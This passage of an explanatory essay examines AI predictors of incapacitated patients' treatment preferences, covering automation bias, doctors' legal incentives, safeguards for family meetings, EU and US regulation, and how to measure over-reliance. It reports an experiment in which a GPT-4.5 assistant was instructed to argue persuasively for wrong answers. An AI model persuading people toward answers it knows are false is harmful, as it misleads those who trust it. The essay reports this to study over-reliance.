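Grayson Baird, who worked on both scan experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have reason to go along with AI, since overruling it and being wrong could count against them later. Their caution causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary follow-up tests. A doctor who defers to a wrong preference prediction could let the patient die or give him treatment he would have refused.

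Suppose the daughter tells the doctor about her father's remark, and the doctor comes to believe that her father would accept dialysis. If jurors reacted as they did to the missed bleed, a doctor whose case reached a jury would have about a 75% chance of losing after going against the prediction and a 50% chance after following it. The doctor's overall risk of losing a lawsuit would then be the same either way only if going against the prediction made a lawsuit a third less likely (0.75 × ⅔ = 0.50). These percentages come from a different kind of case, but they show why the doctor's legal risk depends on who is likely to complain as well as on the prediction.

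If both children want dialysis, giving it is probably safer for the doctor, because the people most likely to sue would be satisfied. If they disagree, either choice could lead to a complaint, and following the prediction gives the doctor a ready defence. The pressure to follow the prediction would be greatest if the children accepted the predicted refusal and only the doctor doubted it, perhaps because of something the father said on admission. The doctor would then risk conflict with the family by questioning the prediction, but would probably face no complaint for keeping quiet.

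Although most doctors don't calculate the odds of a lawsuit at the bedside, Tacconelli and colleagues point out that expectations about malpractice can influence them through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. For example, a hospital might require doctors to write an explanation when they depart from a prediction but not when they follow it. Doctors would keep their authority to decide, but following the prediction would be less work.

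### When an AI recommends ending life support

Doctors might also face disapproval for following AI advice. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never regain consciousness. Participants rated their moral approval of a decision to switch off his life support or keep it on.

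Among 628 English-speaking participants, approval of switching off a patient's life support was 0.76 points lower on a seven-point scale when a robot doctor made the decision than when a human did. Approval of keeping the patient alive did not differ detectably between the two. A Czech sample showed the same pattern.

Leaving the final decision to a human did not remove the disapproval. In another experiment, a doctor or an AI made a recommendation, and a second doctor or a robot reviewed it and decided. Among 401 English-speaking participants, approval of switching off life support was about 0.8 points higher when both were human than in the two versions where an AI made the recommendation. A human doctor made the decision in one of those two versions. Laakasuo and colleagues found a similar drop in Finland. In an experiment with 1,154 people, approval of switching off life support again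 fell as AI handled more of the process, but approval of keeping it on did not.

If a doctor withholds dialysis because a program predicts the patient would refuse it, following the program might give the doctor some legal protection but also make the public judge the doctor more harshly for letting an AI influence a death. The doctor would not face the same conflict if the program predicted acceptance. If doctors anticipate this, they may be more willing to follow predictions in favour of treatment than predictions against it.

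The AI in Andy's story estimated his medical prospects and made a recommendation, but did not predict what he would want. People might object less to a program that seemed to carry out the patient's wishes. Laakasuo and colleagues' experiment with a conscious patient who asked to die offers only weak support for this. When the doctor removed the patient's respirator, the human's advantage over the robot shrank to 0.29 points and was no longer statistically significant, but the data were also consistent with an advantage of 0.70 points. Participants still preferred the human doctor in the other three versions, in which the doctor withheld a respirator, gave risky pain relief or sedated the patient until he died.

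### When a predicted refusal saves money

When a hospital or insurer denies a treatment because it costs too much, the family at least knows whom to blame. A prediction could hide that decision. If a hospital withholds dialysis and cites a prediction that the patient would have refused it, the patient appears to be responsible for a choice that also saved the hospital money.

Some of the surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* feared that someone would use a predictor to deny expensive care. Howard and colleagues note that African Americans, who made up 14 of their 26 interviewees, are especially suspicious of health systems that limit treatment. The fear is plausible. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* lists better allocation of healthcare resources among proponents' arguments for these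 tools. Laakasuo and colleagues quote the developers of a different tool, which predicts whether patients will die, as saying it could help in "optimising the resources available in the hospital" and give families an extra opinion about ending a patient's life.

A predictor could save money and disadvantage poorer patients even if nobody tampered with it. Earp and colleagues mention insurance status as a characteristic a PPP could use. Suppose that among men like the father, 60% of those with good insurance say they would refuse dialysis, compared with 82% of those without it, and the whole difference comes from fear of leaving their families with the bill. The program would be accurate for both groups, but it would recommend less treatment for men without good insurance because treatment is expensive for them.

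The program should not simply ignore money. Several of the Houston surrogates said that the patient had worried about the cost of care. One man had told his family, "We're not rich people," and did not want them to spend everything on keeping him alive when he was "not really there". Under substituted judgment, that concern counts because it was his own, but it is a reason to refuse only if his family would have to pay. Before the daughter accepts the 82%, she should ask who would pay for the dialysis, and whether her father would still refuse if it cost his children nothing. If the hospital could waive the bill and chooses not to, it shares responsibility for a refusal based on that bill, even if the program predicted the refusal accurately.

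## What would keep a prediction one input among several?

Families and doctors may defer to a prediction even when they have the final say. Bioethicists and designers have therefore proposed more specific safeguards, such as hiding the prediction from relatives, asking relatives for their view before showing it to them, or changing what the screen shows. Nobody has tried these in a real family meeting, but researchers have tested some of them on other tasks, with mixed results.

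### Who should see the prediction?

Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno (2023), in *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences*, would give both clinicians and loved ones access to predictions, "with due explanations and as desired". Tretter and Samhammer (2023), in *For the sake of multifacetedness*, reply that relatives should not use a predictor at all. They argue that data tend to make people look less many-sided than they are. A man might be stubborn with doctors but easily persuaded by his grandchildren, and his emails might show only the stubbornness. Relatives can supply what the data miss, but once they see the AI's recommendation they may lose confidence in their own judgment and conform, a risk Ferrario et al. also acknowledge.

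It makes sense to get the daughter's account before she sees the screen, because her agreement is much weaker evidence afterwards. But never showing her the prediction would create other problems. The doctor would be discussing her father's life with her while knowing a figure she did not. If the doctor argued for withholding dialysis because of the 82%, she could not ask whether it referred to lifelong dialysis or a two-week trial. The doctor would also have to combine her account with the prediction, and may over-rely on the prediction too. The experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* broadly agreed that hospitals should offer the prediction to surrogates, and even those who criticized the tool thought so.

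The hospital only has to withhold the prediction until she has given her account. If it writes down what she knows at two o'clock and shows her the prediction at three, the prediction can't have influenced the written account. Tretter and Samhammer could object that she might still abandon her view after seeing the prediction. If she does, the doctor can compare what she says now with the written account and ask what changed her mind.

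The person who takes her account should not have seen the prediction either. A doctor who knows about the 82% might ask, "He wouldn't have wanted to be kept going on machines, would he?" and lead her to agree.

Families may prefer some other arrangement. In *It takes a village to build a good algorithm*, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Gloeckler (2022) want people who have been surrogates to help clinicians, ethicists and designers develop a predictor for intensive care. They plan to test it with users in realistic settings, and those tests could compare showing relatives the prediction immediately, later or never.

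### Asking before telling

Having people record their own answer before they see advice is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Other forms make people wait for the AI's answer, request it, or explain why it might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

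Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. The radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, while the other had to enter provisional answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely revised their answers after seeing the AI disagree. Those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own did only slightly better, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed more of its mistakes. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings in the animals. That is mildly reassuring for decisions about dialysis, although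 a radiologist worried about a dangerous finding can look harder at the X-ray.

Answering first therefore seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports a similar pattern in earlier research, where people who answered first relied less on wrong advice, but experts who did so also made less use of an AI more accurate than they were.

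The harm this stubbornness would do to patients depends on how far the predictor outperforms the family, so asking first carries little risk with a mediocre predictor but could do much more harm with an excellent one. With the 70.6% program, typical surrogates who never changed their answer would match the wishes of only 26 fewer patients in every 1,000 than surrogates who always followed the program. If the figures from the small study by Thiha and colleagues held up, the difference would be 267.

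Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, describes earlier research in which such designs reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. Relatives exhausted by several nights at the hospital may not be inclined to it either. The designs that reduce over-reliance most also tend to be frustrating or cumbersome to use.

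The extra time need not be a serious obstacle. Fogliato and colleagues found that answering first did not make the radiologists slower. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the trial of GPT-4 as a first or second opinion, reports that physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant once the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. A grieving family would need much longer than that to write down what they remember, but many families would already be waiting at the hospital.

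Writing down an answer first may also make it more painful to change one's mind. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversing had led to better outcomes. If the daughter writes "he would accept dialysis" and then agrees to refuse it, she may remember for years what she wrote. Veterinary radiologists who had answered first and disagreed with the AI were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, so a written verdict might make her less willing to listen to her brother. It would probably be better to ask her mainly for evidence: what her father said, when, to whom and about what. She could add a rough percentage in private, without having to defend it in the meeting.

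In an emergency, interviewing the family before showing the prediction may mean that nobody uses the prediction at all. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support on written medical emergency scenarios, and the recommendation appeared only after a recorded voice had finished presenting the case. In 103 of the 306 decisions where a correct recommendation was due, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared. Staff have no time to interview the family when a patient's heart stops, but decisions about dialysis usually allow at least a few hours.

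### What the screen should show

The prediction "He would refuse dialysis" gives the daughter nothing to question. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes a proposed algorithm for resuscitation decisions that would instead report what percentage of people who share certain characteristics with the patient would want CPR if their chance of surviving to leave the hospital were above 30%. A version for the father might read: "Of 100 men like him who imagined needing dialysis for life after a severe stroke, 82 said they would refuse it and 18 said they would accept it."

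This wording makes clear that the figure comes from other people, that some of them disagreed, and that they were imagining lifelong dialysis. The daughter might then ask about the two-week trial. But nobody has shown that families would notice any of this, and in the experiments on stated uncertainty, such wording changed people's confidence more clearly than it improved their judgment. A P4's prediction isn't based on a group of similar men, so its developers could make a comparable statement only if they had checked how many patients given a figure of 82% would actually refuse.

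The same percentage can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a PPP counted how many of the survey respondents who closely resembled the patient refused treatment. If 820 of 1,000 refused, the true share is probably between 80% and 84%. If 9 of 11 refused, the percentage is still 82%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. A family shown "9 of 11" is more likely than one shown "82%" to realise how little evidence supports the prediction.

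Some designers would leave out the recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* explores "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and leaves people to judge it. For the father, the screen might show the strongest passage suggesting that he would accept dialysis next to the strongest suggesting that he would refuse it. This fits the finding by Palod and colleagues that people seemed to judge an AI's answers better when they read arguments on both sides. However, showing one quotation per side can make uneven evidence look balanced. If he wrote a dozen serious messages against life support and made one joke in favour of it, each side would still get one quotation. Showing the number of passages on each side would help, unless he wrote all twelve messages during the same bad week.

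Families should be able to open the original passage. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) discusses clickable references for this purpose, and Marchegiani's Patient Preference Retriever would provide dated links to a patient's statements. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 citing an email from June 1990, in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father was after a stroke. They call this a relevant but not decisive reason, which people should weigh against everything else they know about John. The date matters because John has had decades to change his mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

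Letting the family read the source can reveal private things that a bare percentage would not. The email to the cousin about dialysis might also contain the father's opinion of his son. Patients could decide in advance which messages a program may search and who may read them, but most will not have done so. A hospital could show only the relevant sentences, although that would make it harder for the daughter to tell whether her father was joking.

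Sometimes it is best to show no prediction. Suppose a program is right 85% of the time for half of its patients and 55% of the time for the other half, for an average of 70%. If it gives predictions only for the first half, the other patients' families lose very little, because a figure of 55% should move someone who starts at even odds by just five percentage points. They also avoid the risk that a doctor will treat "55% likely to refuse" as a known wish. Patients with no relatives or friends to speak for them would lose the most, since a weak prediction may be the only personal evidence anyone has. Hospitals would also need to publish how often the program gives no prediction, because otherwise its developers could raise its advertised accuracy by excluding the hard cases.

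Someone also has to word the question, and Earp and colleagues suggest letting staff choose only from well-tested prompts, so that an impatient doctor can't ask whether the father would "really want to be hooked up to machines". This should reduce the effect of loaded wording and stop the family's opinion from influencing the answer. The program may still not behave as designed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 left out the comparison of its own and the physician's reasoning in 10% of the cases where it was supposed to provide one. A fixed list can also lack the right question. If it covers long-term dialysis but not a two-week trial of dialysis, staff have to tell the family so, and not present the nearest answer as if it fitted.

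### Running the meeting

Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for a prediction. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default (the "soft default" that Wendler favours), or a strong default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Only a discussion aid is one input among several. Under either default, the prediction stands if no one objects, and the experiments with pre-ticked forms suggest that many people wouldn't object.

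*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how clinicians used a real system that recommends treatments. Those who found it most useful saw its output as additional evidence to consider alongside their own assessment. They may already have been unusually careful, so telling a doctor to treat a prediction as "one piece of evidence" might not have the same effect.

A trained facilitator could give that instruction and also make sure that the quieter relative has spoken before the family sees the prediction. Afterwards, the facilitator could point out that the program had no access to what the daughter said that morning, and ask what else it might be missing. A social worker or ethics consultant could take this role, as long as they are not responsible for freeing up the bed.

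However, better-run meetings do not necessarily make families feel better. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a trial in which emotional support and frequent contact with clinicians improved families' ratings of communication in intensive care but did not reduce their emotional burden. In another trial, meetings led by palliative care specialists for families of patients with chronic critical illness did not reduce anxiety or depression, and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Neither trial involved a prediction or measured deference, so a facilitator might still protect the daughter's independence. But given these results, a hospital should measure a facilitator's effect on families before assuming it is harmless.

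If a family chooses to use the tool, the counselling that Earp and colleagues propose should warn them, before they agree to see the prediction, that it may contradict what they believe and make them feel worse about their decision. Dana Howard and her co-authors note that surrogates who feel confident about the patient's wishes tend to feel less burdened, and that an accurate predictor could take this confidence away. If the daughter is sure that her father would accept dialysis and the tool shows an 82% chance that he would refuse it, she may make a better decision but feel much worse about it.

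After the meeting, doctors could record a reason for the decision whether or not it matches the prediction, so that following the prediction is no less work than overriding it. Some designs that have reduced over-reliance in other tasks require people to give reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. Doctors might paste in the same sentence every time, however. In a useful note, they would cite something besides the predicted figure or say that they had nothing else, as in "None of us knew his views, so we relied on the prediction." That can be a good reason, and recording it lets anyone reviewing the case see how much the decision depended on the program.

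### What regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Act originally set a compliance date of August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing until August 2028.

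It is unclear whether a preference predictor would count as high-risk. It probably would if it were a medical device, because EU rules generally require an outside body to assess software that informs treatment decisions, and that requirement makes an AI device high-risk. But the legal definition of a medical device centres on purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease, and a developer could argue that a PPP predicts a choice, not a disease. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage but does not mention decisions by surrogates. The triage rule might cover a program if a hospital used its predicted refusals to decide who should get an intensive care bed, but might not cover the same program if it were used in a family meeting.

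Even if Article 14 applied, it would protect the daughter only indirectly, because it concerns the people assigned to oversee the system, who would normally be hospital staff. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI did much worse with flawed advice than with good advice.

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be meant for health professionals and must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. In its 2022 non-binding guidance on these conditions, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or when there is little time to decide. A January 2026 revision was more lenient towards software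 that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This leniency would rarely apply to a preference predictor, which is meant to help people choose between medically reasonable options.

A fine-tuned P4 would struggle to qualify for the exemption, because nobody can reliably trace its answer to particular messages. A program that displayed its sources would have a better chance. But the exemption does not cover software intended for patients or caregivers, so a developer who gave relatives direct access, as Ferrario and colleagues suggest, could face stricter rules than one who gave access only to doctors. These rules apply only if a preference predictor is a medical device, which is as debatable in the United States as in Europe.

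### One meeting from start to finish

Suppose the father's doctors can wait until evening to decide about dialysis. In the morning, one of them confirms that the father left no instructions and never said whether he would want anyone to use a predictor. Before anyone runs the program, the doctor asks the son and daughter whether they want a prediction and warns them that it may contradict what they believe he would want, and both say yes.

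A social worker who has not seen any prediction then talks to them separately. The son writes that he has no idea what his father would want. The daughter writes that last spring her father said he would accept dialysis if he needed it, and she puts the chance that he would refuse at 10%. The social worker asks what he was picturing, and the daughter thinks it was a neighbour who drove himself to the clinic three times a week. She decides that a man who would accept dialysis in her father's present condition is perhaps three times as likely to have said this as one who would refuse, not nine times as her 10% implied. Starting from even odds, she raises her estimated chance of refusal to 25%.

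Meanwhile, a nurse picks a question from the list of tested ones and saves the program's answer without entering anything the family has said. The list has no question about a two-week trial of dialysis, so the nurse notes that the answer is about long-term dialysis.

When the family meets in the afternoon, the social worker reads out both accounts before showing the screen. The son hears about the remark for the first time. The screen shows that 82 of 100 similar men said they would refuse long-term dialysis, and the nurse's note explains the mismatch. If the 82% is reliable and does not already reflect the remark, it should raise the daughter's estimate from 25% to about 60%. Her brother now has the same evidence, so his estimate should be about the same.

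The social worker asks each of them to name one way the prediction could be wrong about their father. The son points out that the men in the survey were not offered a trial of dialysis that they could stop. Both children think wrongly withholding dialysis would be about four times as bad as wrongly giving it, so they would want to be at least 80% sure he would refuse before withholding it. They choose the trial. The doctor records the remark, the mismatch and the chance to stop as the reasons, and sets a date to review the decision.

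| Step | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the family wants a prediction before running it | Pressure from staff who already know the figure | Proposed only |
| Record each relative's account before showing the prediction | Anchoring and forgotten evidence | Tested on other tasks; people resisted more wrong advice but also more right advice |
| Use a tested question and leave out the family's views | Loaded wording, and a program that repeats the family's opinion | Partly tested; GPT-4 overlapped with physicians far less when it had not seen their answers |
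| Read the accounts aloud before showing the screen | One relative treating the prediction as final | Proposed only |
| Show frequencies, limits and dated sources | Mistaking a prediction for a fact about the patient | Parts tested on other tasks, with mixed results |
| Ask how the prediction could be wrong | Accepting it without checking | Tested on other tasks; effective but often frustrating |
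| Record a reason for following or overriding it | Following it because that is less work | Similar designs tested on other tasks |

Nobody has tested all these steps together, and they would take up much of a social worker's day. A hospital that has time for only one should probably record the relatives' accounts before they see the prediction. Even if the relatives still relied on the prediction just as much, the daughter's evidence would be on paper before her brother could say that the prediction settled the matter.

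### Asking while the patient can still answer

A year before his stroke, the father could have answered the question himself. Funer and Hempeler argue that developers should do more to help people answer such questions while they still can. A wish that someone has thought about and expressed is better evidence than a statistical inference. It also has a different moral standing, because writing an advance directive is an act of self-determination and even an accurate prediction is not. They still see a use for predictors when nobody has recorded the patient's wishes.

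AI could make those conversations easier. Language models can put medical information into simpler words and let people explore the possible consequences of a choice. A P4 could also draft a directive for the patient to correct, an idea that Earp and colleagues credit to two of their commentators. The co-pilot NUS Medicine describes is meant to show which values lead to each suggestion and point out where they conflict. If the father said that he wanted to live as long as possible and also that he never wanted to be a burden, the co-pilot could ask him about the conflict while he could still explain.

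*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a 2025 review which found that preference prediction often served clinicians or service efficiency, and that few studies helped patients understand their own preferences. The article also reports a warning from the ethics committee of the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care (SIAARTI) that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

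Patients can over-rely on AI too, as some participants in the workshops run by Sim and colleagues may have done. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that such tools may nudge people towards particular choices, oversimplify trade-offs or give them false information. A draft directive with the boxes already filled in would set defaults, like those that influenced patients' choices in the trials by Halpern and colleagues. The father should therefore fill in a blank form before he sees the program's suggestions.

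The larger doubt is whether planning ahead works. Earp and colleagues note that decades of effort have persuaded relatively few people to write directives. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler reply that these failures are a reason to make planning tools easier to use and update. They cite a review in which web-based programs improved people's knowledge and led more of them to document their wishes, but another review found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope". Even a better document will not help much if it is too vague for the decision at hand or if nobody can find it when it is needed.

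A patient could also use the conversation to say how others should use a predictor. Howard and her co-authors suggest that advance directives could let people state whether they want one used at all. The father could have said who may read his messages, and whether what his daughter says should count for more than the program's prediction. He might also have said, "Try dialysis for two weeks, and stop if I still don't know the children." His son and daughter would now have his own answer to the question they face, and little reason to ask what 82 out of 100 other men would do.

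## How could over-reliance be detected when the patient cannot confirm the answer?

The son and daughter may never learn whether their father would have agreed to the two-week trial of dialysis, and the hospital may not find out what the patients in its next fifty cases would have wanted either. People usually work out how far to trust a tool by noticing its mistakes, but a preference predictor's mistakes mostly stay hidden. The patient can't answer at the time and may die. Earp and colleagues point out that even if he recovers, he may not give the answer he would have given before he fell ill, because the illness may have changed his values.

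Checking predictions only with patients who recover can also give a misleading picture of a program's errors. Belanger reports that Ahmad can verify his models at Harborview only if patients survive and later confirm the choice. Suppose a program is right for 80% of 1,000 patients, predicts refusal for half of them, and families follow every prediction. The 500 patients who go without treatment all die, including 100 who would have accepted it. Of the 500 who receive treatment, half recover well enough to answer, and 50 of those say they would have refused. The hospital would learn about these 50 cases of unwanted treatment, but not about the 100 patients who died without treatment they would have accepted.

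### Trust without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people can't see a system's mistakes. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In one experiment, the fifth discussion covered a question the student had answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

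When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, 67% gave in to the assistant that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance, so four wrong answers in a row had not made students noticeably more careful.

Jones and colleagues also found that trust in the assistant started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. If families react the same way, their trust in a predictor may stay at the level set by the hospital's first description of it. A bare statement of the answer persuaded fewer students than a conversation did (17% against 42%), so a percentage might sway a family less than a conversational P4. But without feedback, students didn't adjust to how often the bare statements had been right either.

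The participants were students answering factual questions, and a daughter knows far more about her father than most of them knew about physics, which could help her. On the first question they discussed, before the assistant had a track record, students in two of the experiments gave in more often when it was right (84%) than when it was wrong (57%). Jones and colleagues suggest that this was because students were confident about those questions. The difference disappeared on the questions they were least sure of, and the son is similarly unsure.

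### Why agreement proves so little

If families agree with a hospital's predictor 90% of the time, that rate alone does not show whether they rely on it too much. In another of the experiments without feedback, students gave in to the assistant on the question they were least confident about 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong, so those rates could not have shown which assistant was reliable. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) explains that well-calibrated trust follows a system's actual capability, so neither high nor low trust is good in itself.

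Asking families how much they trust the predictor would not be enough to detect over-reliance either. The students in that experiment rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also warns that people's stated beliefs about an AI can change while their reliance on it does not. Researchers therefore need to record whether people follow the tool as well as what they say about it.

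Some over-reliance can be detected even if nobody knows what the patient wanted. Suppose a relative thinks the patient is equally likely to accept or refuse a treatment, sees a prediction that refusal is 55% likely and, with no other new information, becomes 90% sure of refusal. That relative has given the prediction too much weight, whether or not the patient would have refused. But this check can't show whether the 55% was reliable, or how often families abandon a correct view.

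### Testing with patients who can still answer

To count cases of over-reliance, researchers need patients who can supply the answer. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors as researchers already test surrogates, on hypothetical cases that competent patients have answered. In a study of over-reliance, the surrogate would also guess the patient's answers, see a prediction for each case, and then guess again. Researchers could then count how often surrogates replaced a correct guess with a wrong prediction.

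The Treat-Me-ACP questionnaire, described in *Measuring patients' medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, could supply the cases. It asks about five treatments in each of five health states. Patients answer on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", so researchers could separate strong preferences from weak ones.

Some surrogates would change their guesses on a second attempt even if they saw no prediction. Jones and colleagues estimated how often this happens from people's confidence, assuming that a completely unsure person would switch half the time and a completely certain person would never switch. It would be safer to have a comparison group guess twice without seeing a prediction. If 10% of correct guesses change in that group and 30% change after a wrong prediction, the prediction accounts for about 20 percentage points. Another group should see the prediction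 before guessing, because people tend to resist advice more once they have committed to an answer.

The patients' answers are an imperfect standard too, because they can change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. Among the better studies, the share who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 61% gave a stable answer about how important it was to extend their lives, but at least 80% were stable on each of the other five priorities, such as comfort and independence.

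This instability can make good decisions look like over-reliance. Suppose surrogates are right about a patient's settled wish 65% of the time, a program is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the questionnaire records the opposite of the settled wish in a random 10% of cases. In 1,000 decisions, researchers would count 145 in which the surrogate seemed right and the program wrong. In 28 of those, nearly one in five, the program would actually be right and the surrogate wrong, so a surrogate who switched to the program's answer would have been correct. Asking patients twice and analysing their consistent answers separately would reduce the problem, but dropping the inconsistent patients would leave out people whose families may find the decision hardest.

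How closely hypothetical choices match real ones is also uncertain. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* combined studies that used only hypothetical scenarios and found that 19% of patients were willing to have life-sustaining treatment. In one study of patients with advanced cancer who were actually facing the situation, 23% wanted treatment to extend life as far as possible. The figures are close, but they come from different people answering different questions, and they could be close even if many individuals would change their minds when the situation became real.

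Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, by comparing predictions with what these patients say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover. This would bring the patients' answers closer to the real decision. The surrogates' task would still be artificial, because they would be guessing the patient's answers rather than deciding whether the patient lives.

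Detecting over-reliance also depends on who takes part in the study. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found little research on people over 80 or from ethnic minorities. In the 20 studies that recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were white. A study that recruited the same kinds of people could miss over-reliance in families whose relatives' wishes the program predicts badly.

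### How many decisions would a study need?

Researchers can detect harmful deference only in decisions where the surrogate is right and the program is wrong. If surrogates are right 65% of the time, the program is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, these cases make up 13% of decisions (0.65 × 0.20). Sixty decisions, about as many as in the study of 12 patients and their surrogates, would include about eight such cases. They would also include about 17 in which the program is right and could correct the surrogate, so a small study is likely to show the program's benefits more clearly than its harms.

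Suppose researchers want to estimate how often surrogates give up a correct answer, to within 10 percentage points either way with 95% confidence. In the worst case, when the true rate is 50%, they need

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 96

informative cases. At 13% of decisions, that means about 740 decisions. Comparing two screens would take more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a written rationale lowers resistance to wrong advice from 80% to 65%, researchers would need about 135 informative cases in each group, or more than 1,000 decisions per group.

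Shared errors push the numbers up further. In the CORA study by Chanda and colleagues, only 48 of the 736 decisions were informative in this sense, compared with about 65 if the errors had been independent. The researchers could therefore narrow physicians' overall resistance to wrong advice only to between 51% and 78%.

Relatives and preference predictors may share errors because both fall back on what most people want. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) re-examined an evaluation of language models that stood in for individual survey participants. The models were 89.0% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers, while predicting the average answer to each question was 92.6% as accurate. A program that predicts the average answer and a relative who guesses the typical one will be wrong about the same patients.

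Repeated answers from one family also count for less than answers from separate families, since a stubborn son will probably be stubborn in every case. The usual correction multiplies the required number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of informative cases per family and *ρ* measures how alike one family's reactions are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (always the same). The table assumes that each family answers 25 questions and that *ρ* is 0.2, which is a guess. The last column would be higher if a few families supplied most of the informative cases.

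| Where the wrong predictions come from | Informative decisions | Decisions needed if all are independent | Families needed with 25 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own errors, independent of the surrogate's | 13% | 740 | 43 |
| The program's own errors, more of them shared with the surrogate | 10% | 960 | 50 |
| Planted errors in 20% of cases, all where the surrogate was right | 20% | 480 | 35 |
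| Planted errors in a random half of cases | 32.5% | 295 | 29 |

Planted errors reduce the number of families needed, but by less than they reduce the number of decisions needed, because extra cases from the same family partly repeat the same information. On these assumptions, at least 20 families would be needed, however many questions each one answered.

### Is it acceptable to plant errors?

Researchers already know the patient's answer and the surrogate's first guess, so they can plant every error where the surrogate was right. This lets them study fewer families while keeping errors to 20% of predictions and truthfully telling participants that four in five are correct. Making half of the predictions wrong would require even fewer families, but participants would be judging a much less accurate program than the one the hospital plans to use.

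The errors also have to be believable. If the program predicted that a lifelong Jehovah's Witness would accept a blood transfusion, families could easily reject the prediction, and the study would underestimate their over-reliance. Researchers could use wrong predictions from an earlier, weaker version of the program, which would at least be mistakes that a real system had made.

Jones and colleagues told students on the consent form that some deception would be necessary and that they would get a full explanation afterwards. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct. At the end, students learned that the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for preset answers, and they received the correct answer to every question.

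That last step is harder when the questions concern someone's husband. A wife who learns the correct answers also learns what he privately said about dying and how often she misjudged him, so he would need to agree to this beforehand. She might also remember a planted prediction, such as "82% likely to refuse," in a real emergency years later and forget that it was false. The debriefing should include the husband, who can tell her what he wants, and the couple should take home a written record of his actual answers.

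Researchers could avoid deception by announcing that some predictions are deliberately wrong. Participants would then probably be more suspicious than a family in a hospital, so the study would tend to underestimate over-reliance. Researchers could instead show only the program's own predictions, including its mistakes, but they would then need to recruit more families. They should never deliberately introduce an error into the care of a patient who has really lost capacity, because the family might believe it and let the patient die.

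### What a hospital pilot could record

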